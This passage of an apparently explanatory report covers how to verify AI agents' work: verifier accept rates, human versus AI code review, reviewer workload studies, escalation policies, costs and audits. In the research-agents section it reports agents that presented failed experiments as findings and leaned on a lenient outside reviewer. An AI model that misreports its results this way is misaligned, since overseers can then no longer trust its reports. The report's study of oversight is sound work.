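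Mistakes matter more in clinical records, because a doctor may act on a wrong entry before anyone corrects it. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated medical record system, the runs that Kwok and colleagues selected with LLM-as-a-Verifier were correct 73.3 percent of the time, so more than one task in four had a wrong result. A program can confirm that an agent ordered the blood test it was told to order, but it can't determine from that entry whether the test was appropriate for the patient.

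### Professional documents

A program can usually check some features of a report, a contract or a financial model, such as whether the figures add up or every section is present. Usefulness to the reader is harder to specify. METR suspects that GDPval-AA, a benchmark of this kind of professional work, overstates real usefulness much as SWE-bench does.

A common way to defend an automatic grader is to report how often it agrees with an expert. If both make accept-or-reject decisions and the expert accepts a share p of the documents, they agree on a share

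pt + (1 − p)(1 − f).

The rate of agreement with the expert doesn't determine precision. At p = 0.5, a grader with a t of 75 percent and an f of 25 percent agrees with the expert 75 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the documents it accepts are good. A grader with a t of 50.5 percent and an f of 0.5 percent agrees with the expert just as often, but 99 percent of the documents it accepts are good. Anyone deciding whether to drop the reviewer therefore needs to know t and f separately.

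Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how accurate any grader can appear. METR found that experts would accept only 68 percent of the code that other experts had approved, so even a grader that perfectly copied one expert would often seem wrong to another.

### Research

An open-ended research question has no answer key, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further credit for experiments.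 The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and a simple program could have checked their length.

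The agents had access to automatic reviewers. One was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

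Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. The two correct rejections therefore don't show that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research. They are statistically compatible with any f up to 78 percent, and they provide no information about t. Measuring either rate properly would take many papers of known quality, and experts would need days to judge each one.

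The experiment has weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues still consider the rejections clear-cut, and they have published the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others can judge.

### Is hard-to-verify work where human review remains?

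Human review will probably narrow to work that is hard to verify, because a person has to check the work when no automatic verifier is good enough. Training is another reason to expect this. Developers can easily train agents on tasks that a program scores, and METR observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always of this kind. Agents therefore tend to improve fastest on the work that is easiest to check.

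When work is harder to verify, the agent's success rate and the verifier are both worse, and the effects multiply. With a success rate p of 0.9 and a verifier whose t/f is 20, an accepted run is correct 99.4 percent of the time. With a p of 0.3 and a t/f of 3, it is correct 56 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents fit this pattern. They did well at the engineering, where an error message or a failed experiment gave them immediate feedback, but badly at judging whether their paper was any good.

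But people still do a good deal of review on work that counts as verifiable. METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, Sumner read code throughout a port with more than a million automatic checks, and mathematicians are still studying a theorem that Lean has accepted. Sorting whole occupations into verifiable and unverifiable would miss that most tasks have parts a program can check and parts it can't. For the web shop, a test can check the total on an order, but not whether the next developer will be able to understand the patch.

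AI judges are also extending automatic verification to work that used to have none. Asgari and colleagues' judges improved a customer-service agent with no labelled examples, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the faults that the experts found. Neither result shows that human review is unnecessary. Asgari and colleagues also tried adjusting their judges with ten tasks marked by a simulated expert, which helped a little. Ten tasks are enough to tune a verifier but far too few to certify one. Even if all ten were wrong runs and the verifier rejected every one, f could still be as high as 26 percent.

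People may be unable to check this work either, which is the most awkward difficulty for the claim. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. If one committee's decisions count as the truth, the other has a t of 50 percent and an f of 17 percent, so its t/f is 3, about the same as that of the SWE-World reward model. Some of the disagreement must reflect different tastes, but it still leaves authors without a dependable verdict.

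The new mathematics is even harder for people to assess. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

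Work can be hard to verify for two reasons, and people have an advantage in only one of them. The first is that what users want can be hard to write down, as with the readability of a patch or the value of a research question. A maintainer or a researcher can judge these because they are among the users. The second is that the work can be too long or intricate to follow. A person then has no advantage over an AI judge, and a Lean proof of the right statement is stronger evidence than a referee's approval.

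## Human reviewers and how to divide the work with them

A person who reads a patch and decides whether to merge it is also a verifier, with a true-accept rate t, a false-accept rate f and a price per decision. Comparisons between human and automated verifiers often leave out the human errors. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of human patches that their projects had already merged, so t for people can be well below one. It is harder to measure f for people, because a bug that a reviewer misses isn't counted until someone else finds it.

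### How many bugs people and AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of AI reviewers with 1,000 tasks drawn from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Half of the tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged, and half contain a bug that got past review and was fixed later. The AI reviewer isn't told that there is a bug. It reads the change, explores the project and lists its comments in order of severity, and it succeeds if one of the top five identifies the bug.

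The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9 percent of the bugs overall, including 79.6 percent of those that people had caught and 64.2 percent of those that people had missed. Five months earlier, the overall figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7 percent.

The test doesn't show how often people catch bugs, because the researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds. It does allow a comparison for any assumed human rate. If people catch a share h of the bugs that eventually come to light, the AI catches

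0.796h + 0.642(1 − h).

This is higher than h whenever h is below 76 percent. A person and the AI together catch

h + 0.642(1 − h),

which is 82 percent if h is one half. Calculations of this kind usually have to assume that the two reviewers err independently. This one doesn't, because Yang and colleagues measured the AI's catch rate separately on the bugs that people missed.

It assumes that people read just as carefully when an AI has commented first. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor problems, but the developers found no more of the serious ones and saved no time. AI reviewers also did much worse on one large company's private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the project that the change itself didn't show. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found.

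Every task in the test contains a bug, so the results don't measure t. A reviewer could make five complaints about every correct patch without lowering its score. Other evidence suggests that false alarms are a serious weakness. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those made by people. Adoption doesn't measure correctness, because developers can ignore good suggestions, but someone still has to read the suggestions that aren't adopted.

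People and AI also raise different points in review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gave ChatGPT 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT repeated only 10 percent of the reviewers' suggestions for improving the code, and about 40 percent of its additional points were meaningful. By that count, replacing human reviewers with AI would lose most of their suggestions. Using AI alongside them would add some useful points, but more useless ones.

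A second AI reviewer helps more if it is a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors, while one review from each of two models found 85. In the mixed pair, one review found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common. Two independent reviews with the same individual totals would have shared only about 24 errors and found about 96 between them.

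### What has happened to reviewers' workload

Agents have increased the amount of code waiting for review faster than firms have increased their capacity to review it. The broadest evidence comes from a working paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reported that the average time to review and merge a change had risen by 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* shows that this figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, with data up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms up to August. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that version's estimate of the rise in time from submission to approval as 56.1 percent.

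The number of days a change waits for review doesn't measure the hours reviewers spend on it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent, while the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose by 35.7 percent. This suggests that reviewers spend only about 6 percent more time on each change (1.434 / 1.357), so most of the extra labour goes into handling more changes.

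Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so review at these firms seems to be keeping up with the load. However, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, the firms chose when to adopt agents, and a firm that pays for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. Woodruff also points out that the data include bug reports but not outages.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a different response in the records of one software firm. It followed 802 developers whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output of merged changes with AI. Ten months later, output per developer was close to double. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverts and later fixes didn't become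 more frequent.

The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations: the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, the old reviews caught little that mattered, or some of the new bugs haven't surfaced yet. The study can't distinguish between them. It covers one firm that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and the researchers treat the firm's gains as an upper bound on what others could expect.

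At Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, reviewers wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change. Open-source AI projects look more like He and colleagues' company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI and to 46 percent on changes made without it. Since comments fell on both, reviewers seem to be overstretched in general, not just dismissive of AI code.

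Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understand the intent of the code without following every detail, and another 11 percent mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Reviewers who mostly check this add little if an automated verifier has already run the tests.

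AI assistance can lengthen reviewers' work. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written patches responding to their comments, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The delay disappeared when the company collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the change's author. In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent said they check whether AI comments on a change are valid, but only 25 percent said they use AI to decide which changes deserve most attention.

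More computing doesn't easily make up for a shortage of reviewers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in producing software, so each is a poor replacement for the other. Review is also hard to hand to newcomers. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. The practical problem is how to use limited expert hours where they prevent the most harm.

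### Deliver, retry or escalate

After each run, the system can deliver the result if the verifier accepts it, retry if the verifier rejects it and another run is worthwhile, or escalate the task to a person.

Suppose 1,000 tasks arrive with the same mix of difficulty as before, half with a 90 percent success rate and half with a 10 percent success rate. The verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and each task gets at most seven runs. The success formula for accepted runs gives the following outcome.

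| | Easy half | Hard half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered and correct | 499 | 235 | 735 |
| Delivered and wrong | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Escalated | 0 | 241 | 241 |

The system delivers 759 results without any review, and 3.2 percent of them are wrong.

An escalated task usually requires a person to do more than review the agent's runs. When the verifier has rejected all seven runs on a hard task, the chance that any of them was correct is only 7.5 percent. About 18 of the 241 tasks have a correct run for a reviewer to find, and someone has to do the other 223 by hand or find a better way to instruct the agent.

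A stricter pass mark trades wrong deliveries for escalations. The next table assumes four plausible settings of one scoring verifier.

| Pass mark | t | f | Delivered | Wrong | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.97 | 0.05 | 829 | 107 (12.9%) | 171 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.01 | 759 | 24 (3.2%) | 241 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 0.002 | 703 | 5 (0.7%) | 297 |
| Very strict | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 644 | 1 (0.2%) | 356 |

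Moving from loose to medium adds less than one escalation for each error it prevents. Moving from medium to strict adds three, and from strict to very strict about fifteen. Whether the last step is worth it depends on how much harm an error does.

Real verifiers may not offer such good settings. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the best model-written verifiers had a t of 56.5 percent and an f of up to 3.7 percent. At those rates, the system would deliver 738 results, up to 93 of them wrong.

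#### Counting the accepted runs

If all seven runs finish before the system chooses one, the number of accepted runs is useful evidence of how hard the task is, but most selection rules don't use it. With the medium pass mark, the verifier accepts an average of 5.7 of the seven runs on an easy task and 0.7 on a hard one. So if the system delivers a result when only one or two runs were accepted, the task is almost certainly hard.

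There are about 248 such deliveries, and they include 22 of the 24 wrong ones. If a person reads only these, the other 511 go out unread with a precision of 99.7 percent. This improvement comes from distinguishing results that barely passed from those where nearly every run passed, using the same verifier.

The rule fails when wrong runs share a mistake that the verifier also misses, because all seven may then pass. A user should therefore check on old tasks whether a high count predicts correctness.

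#### Escalating because of the stakes

A change may also need human review because of what it affects, whatever the verifier's result. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, permissions, database structure and interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. By this rule, the web shop's tax patch would go to a person even if every run passed, because it changes what customers pay. Gill also said that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers there who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves.

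In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) also considers how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that its only author may rewrite next week needs little review, but a team that maintains a program for ten years also uses review to learn how the program works, and no verifier does that learning for them. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs when changes are large and mixed, or when recognising a bug requires reasoning about distant parts of the code, which is a reason to send such changes to people sooner.

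### What each arrangement costs

With a verifier and no review, the average cost of a task is

n × (run + check) + (share escalated) × D + (share wrong) × L,

where D is the cost of doing a task by hand and L the loss from a wrong delivery. With one run and a human reviewer, it is

run + review + (share rejected) × D + (share missed) × L.

Prices for agent runs vary widely. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. The heaviest AI users among its customers' developers spent $35.20 per coding day, or $4.40 an hour over an eight-hour day. That hourly figure can serve as the price of a substantial run. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics for checking work cost 29 cents per task.

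Labour is more expensive. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that a person took about ten minutes to decide whether a warning from a bug-finding program was real, or about three with an AI-written explanation. Reading a whole patch should take longer. If a review takes 20 minutes, doing a task by hand takes two hours, and a developer costs $100 an hour, then a review costs about $33 and a task done by hand costs $200.

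The table applies these prices to the same 1,000 tasks, on the assumption that a human reviewer accepts 90 percent of correct work and 10 percent of wrong work, and that tasks done by hand are correct. "Doubtful" deliveries are those with only one or two accepted runs out of seven. Amounts are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Arrangement | Runs and checks | Reading | Work by hand | Total before losses | Wrong deliveries |
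|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, a person reads everything | $4,400 | $33,300 | $100,000 | $137,700 | 50 |
| Seven runs, nobody reads | $31,100 | $0 | $48,200 | $79,300 | 24 |
| Seven runs, a person reads doubtful deliveries | $31,100 | $8,300 | $56,800 | $96,100 | 4 |
| Seven runs, a person reads every delivery | $31,100 | $25,300 | $67,200 | $123,600 | 2 |

Seven runs save money mainly because they halve the number of tasks that people have to do themselves. The saving on reading is smaller.

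Reading the doubtful deliveries prevents 20 errors for about $830 each, including the cost of good work the reviewer wrongly sends back. Reading all the others as well costs about $17,500 for each further error prevented. A firm that loses $100 from a wrong delivery should therefore read none, one that loses $5,000 should read only the doubtful ones, and one that loses $50,000 should read everything.

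These conclusions depend heavily on the verifier. With the model-written verifier above, seven runs without review would produce up to 93 wrong deliveries, compared with 50 from a single run with review. The single run with review would then be better if a wrong delivery cost more than about $1,260.

Any savings also depend on the price of a run. Sun and colleagues' short command-line runs cost two cents each, and at that price the 7,000 runs would cost $140. If each run cost $35.20, which is what a heavy user spends in a day, they would cost $246,400, more than the $200,000 it would cost to do all 1,000 tasks by hand.

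The same prices settle when to retry, if runs happen one at a time. Another run is worthwhile if

s × D > (run + check) + w × L,

where s is the chance that the verifier will accept the run and w the chance that it will accept it wrongly. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, which lowers s and raises w. Before the first run, trying the agent is worthwhile as long as a wrong delivery costs less than about $17,300. After one rejection the limit is $5,300, after two it is $2,500, and after three it is $1,900. A firm that would lose $3,000 from a wrong delivery should therefore escalate after two rejections, even though further runs are cheap.

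### Auditing what nobody reads

A firm that delivers work without reading it needs a way to find out how much of it is wrong. One way is an audit, in which somebody thoroughly checks each delivery in a random sample. Only 22 percent of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach production.

If the precision were exactly 99 percent, a random sample of m deliveries would contain no errors with probability 0.99^m. That probability first drops below 5 percent at m = 299. A random sample of 299 deliveries with no errors therefore supports a precision of at least 99 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the auditors find one error, the sample has to grow to 473.

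Measuring precision this way is easier than measuring f, because nobody has to collect hundreds of runs known to be wrong. But a system that only just meets the standard will usually fail the audit. A system with a true precision of 99.5 percent has a 22 percent chance of producing 299 clean results, and one with a true precision of 99.9 percent has a 74 percent chance.

The auditors also have to judge deliveries correctly. If they catch only half of the wrong deliveries they see, the sample has to be twice as large, about 598. If they misread the bug report in the same way as the agent, no sample is large enough. An audit should therefore be slower and more careful than an ordinary review. At an hour per delivery, 299 checks would cost about $30,000. That is far too much for a batch of 759 deliveries, but only $3 per delivery if the firm makes 10,000. The firm needs a new audit after a change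 of model, because the verifier's false-accept rate may have changed.

A large number of checks may cover only a few independent cases. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect ...*, compared four ways of running AI code review on the same eight cases. One set of results had no errors in 178 claims, which would normally put the error rate below about 2 percent. Kwon declines to use that figure as an upper limit because the claims weren't independent and the checking wasn't complete. Similarly, a reviewer who checks 299 patches to one checkout page learns little about the agent's work on the rest of the shop.

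### Pilots and selective checking

These calculations all need values for p, t and f, which Iyengar proposes getting from a labelled pilot. The user runs each task in a set many times, typically 8 to 64, and records whether each run was correct and the verifier's verdict on it. From these records, a planner called SPLIT estimates how the success rate varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and whether the verifier makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others. It then predicts the success of every combination of models, runs and checks that fits the budget, and picks the best.

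The choice can be hard to make by intuition. If one call to an AI judge costs as much as a run, a budget of 12 units per task covers six runs with one call each or three runs with three calls each. The second option gives a more reliable judgment of each run but fewer runs to choose from. On public data from seven benchmarks, SPLIT's choices fell 0.02 to 0.8 points short of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

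The forecasts don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the planner overestimates every option by five points, it still ranks them correctly. Only errors that favour one option over another can change the ranking.

Iyengar's planner maximises the share of tasks solved, so it treats abstaining and delivering a wrong answer as equally bad. A firm that loses far more from a wrong answer than from an abstention would have to replace this target with the cost formula above. The pilot also requires correct labels, which Iyengar's benchmarks already had but which a firm has to pay people to produce for its own kind of work.

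Checking can also be selective within a run. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks one before the agent acts. To create the training data, the researchers replayed different actions at the same point in a task, observed the results, and had GPT-5.6 grade them.

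The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to a single run without checks.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Best of three runs, chosen by LLM-as-a-Verifier | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Coverage of three runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

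SWE-VERIFIER prompted for alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of steps. It did at least as well as choosing among three complete runs, for about a third of the cost or less. But the gains are under two points, not much larger than the variation between repetitions. Zou and colleagues also counted the small model as free to run. Even without the special training, the small model raised MiniMax-M2.7's score to 76.9 percent, so most of the benefit came from pausing at doubtful steps and comparing options.

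The first experiments with SWE-VERIFIER suggest pausing to compare alternatives only when the agent is about to finish, when it can still run another test. This gave 76.6 percent, while comparing alternatives at every step gave 76.0 percent and cost nearly twice as much. SWE-VERIFIER raises a run's success rate but doesn't certify the result, so the user still needs a final verifier to select which results a person should review.

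### Work that moves to before the run

Human reviewers may apply rules that nobody has written down. Someone has to write those rules down before an automatic verifier can take over. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested small programs with planted bugs that counted as errors only under the conventions of a particular field. One program charged a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets, and another scheduled aircraft maintenance only after two limits had both been reached, when either should have been enough. AI reviewers caught between 0 and 100 percent of such bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was. The code looked sensible, so a reviewer who didn't know the convention had no reason to flag it. Tests written from the stated rules targeted the same bugs directly.

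The experiments used only five functions each, and the researchers wrote the tests knowing which bugs they had planted, so the results illustrate the problem more than they measure it. In the web shop, some correct patches may fail because they round the tax on each item while the test rounds it on the whole order. A better model or more runs can't settle which rounding method is right, so someone who knows the tax rules has to decide. Writing that decision into the requirement once takes less time than making it again in every review.

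*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that written specifications also reduce the amount of code that reaches reviewers and the number of defects in it. This is plausible, but the argument is based on a general theory of bottlenecks, not a measured drop in review time. Gill told Kerner that when programming was expensive, managers filtered ideas before anyone wrote code, but now that almost anyone can turn an idea into code, everything piles up at review. Rejecting a task before it runs avoids seven runs, seven checks and possibly an escalation.

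People also have to choose the tests and examples to judge the verifier by. Yin and colleagues recommended trying it on several different solutions known to work, and a good set of known failures is just as important. Mistakes here do more harm than a tired reviewer's, because a case missing from a test affects every run of every task that uses the test. The hours people save on reading patches are probably best spent reading requirements and tests, which are shorter and change less often.

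Someone also has to decide how much a wrong delivery costs before setting the pass mark. An overcharged customer might cost the web shop a $50 refund, or $5,000 if the mistake brings in the tax authority. At the prices above, the shop should deliver every patch that passes if a mistake costs $50, but have a developer read the doubtful ones if it costs $5,000.
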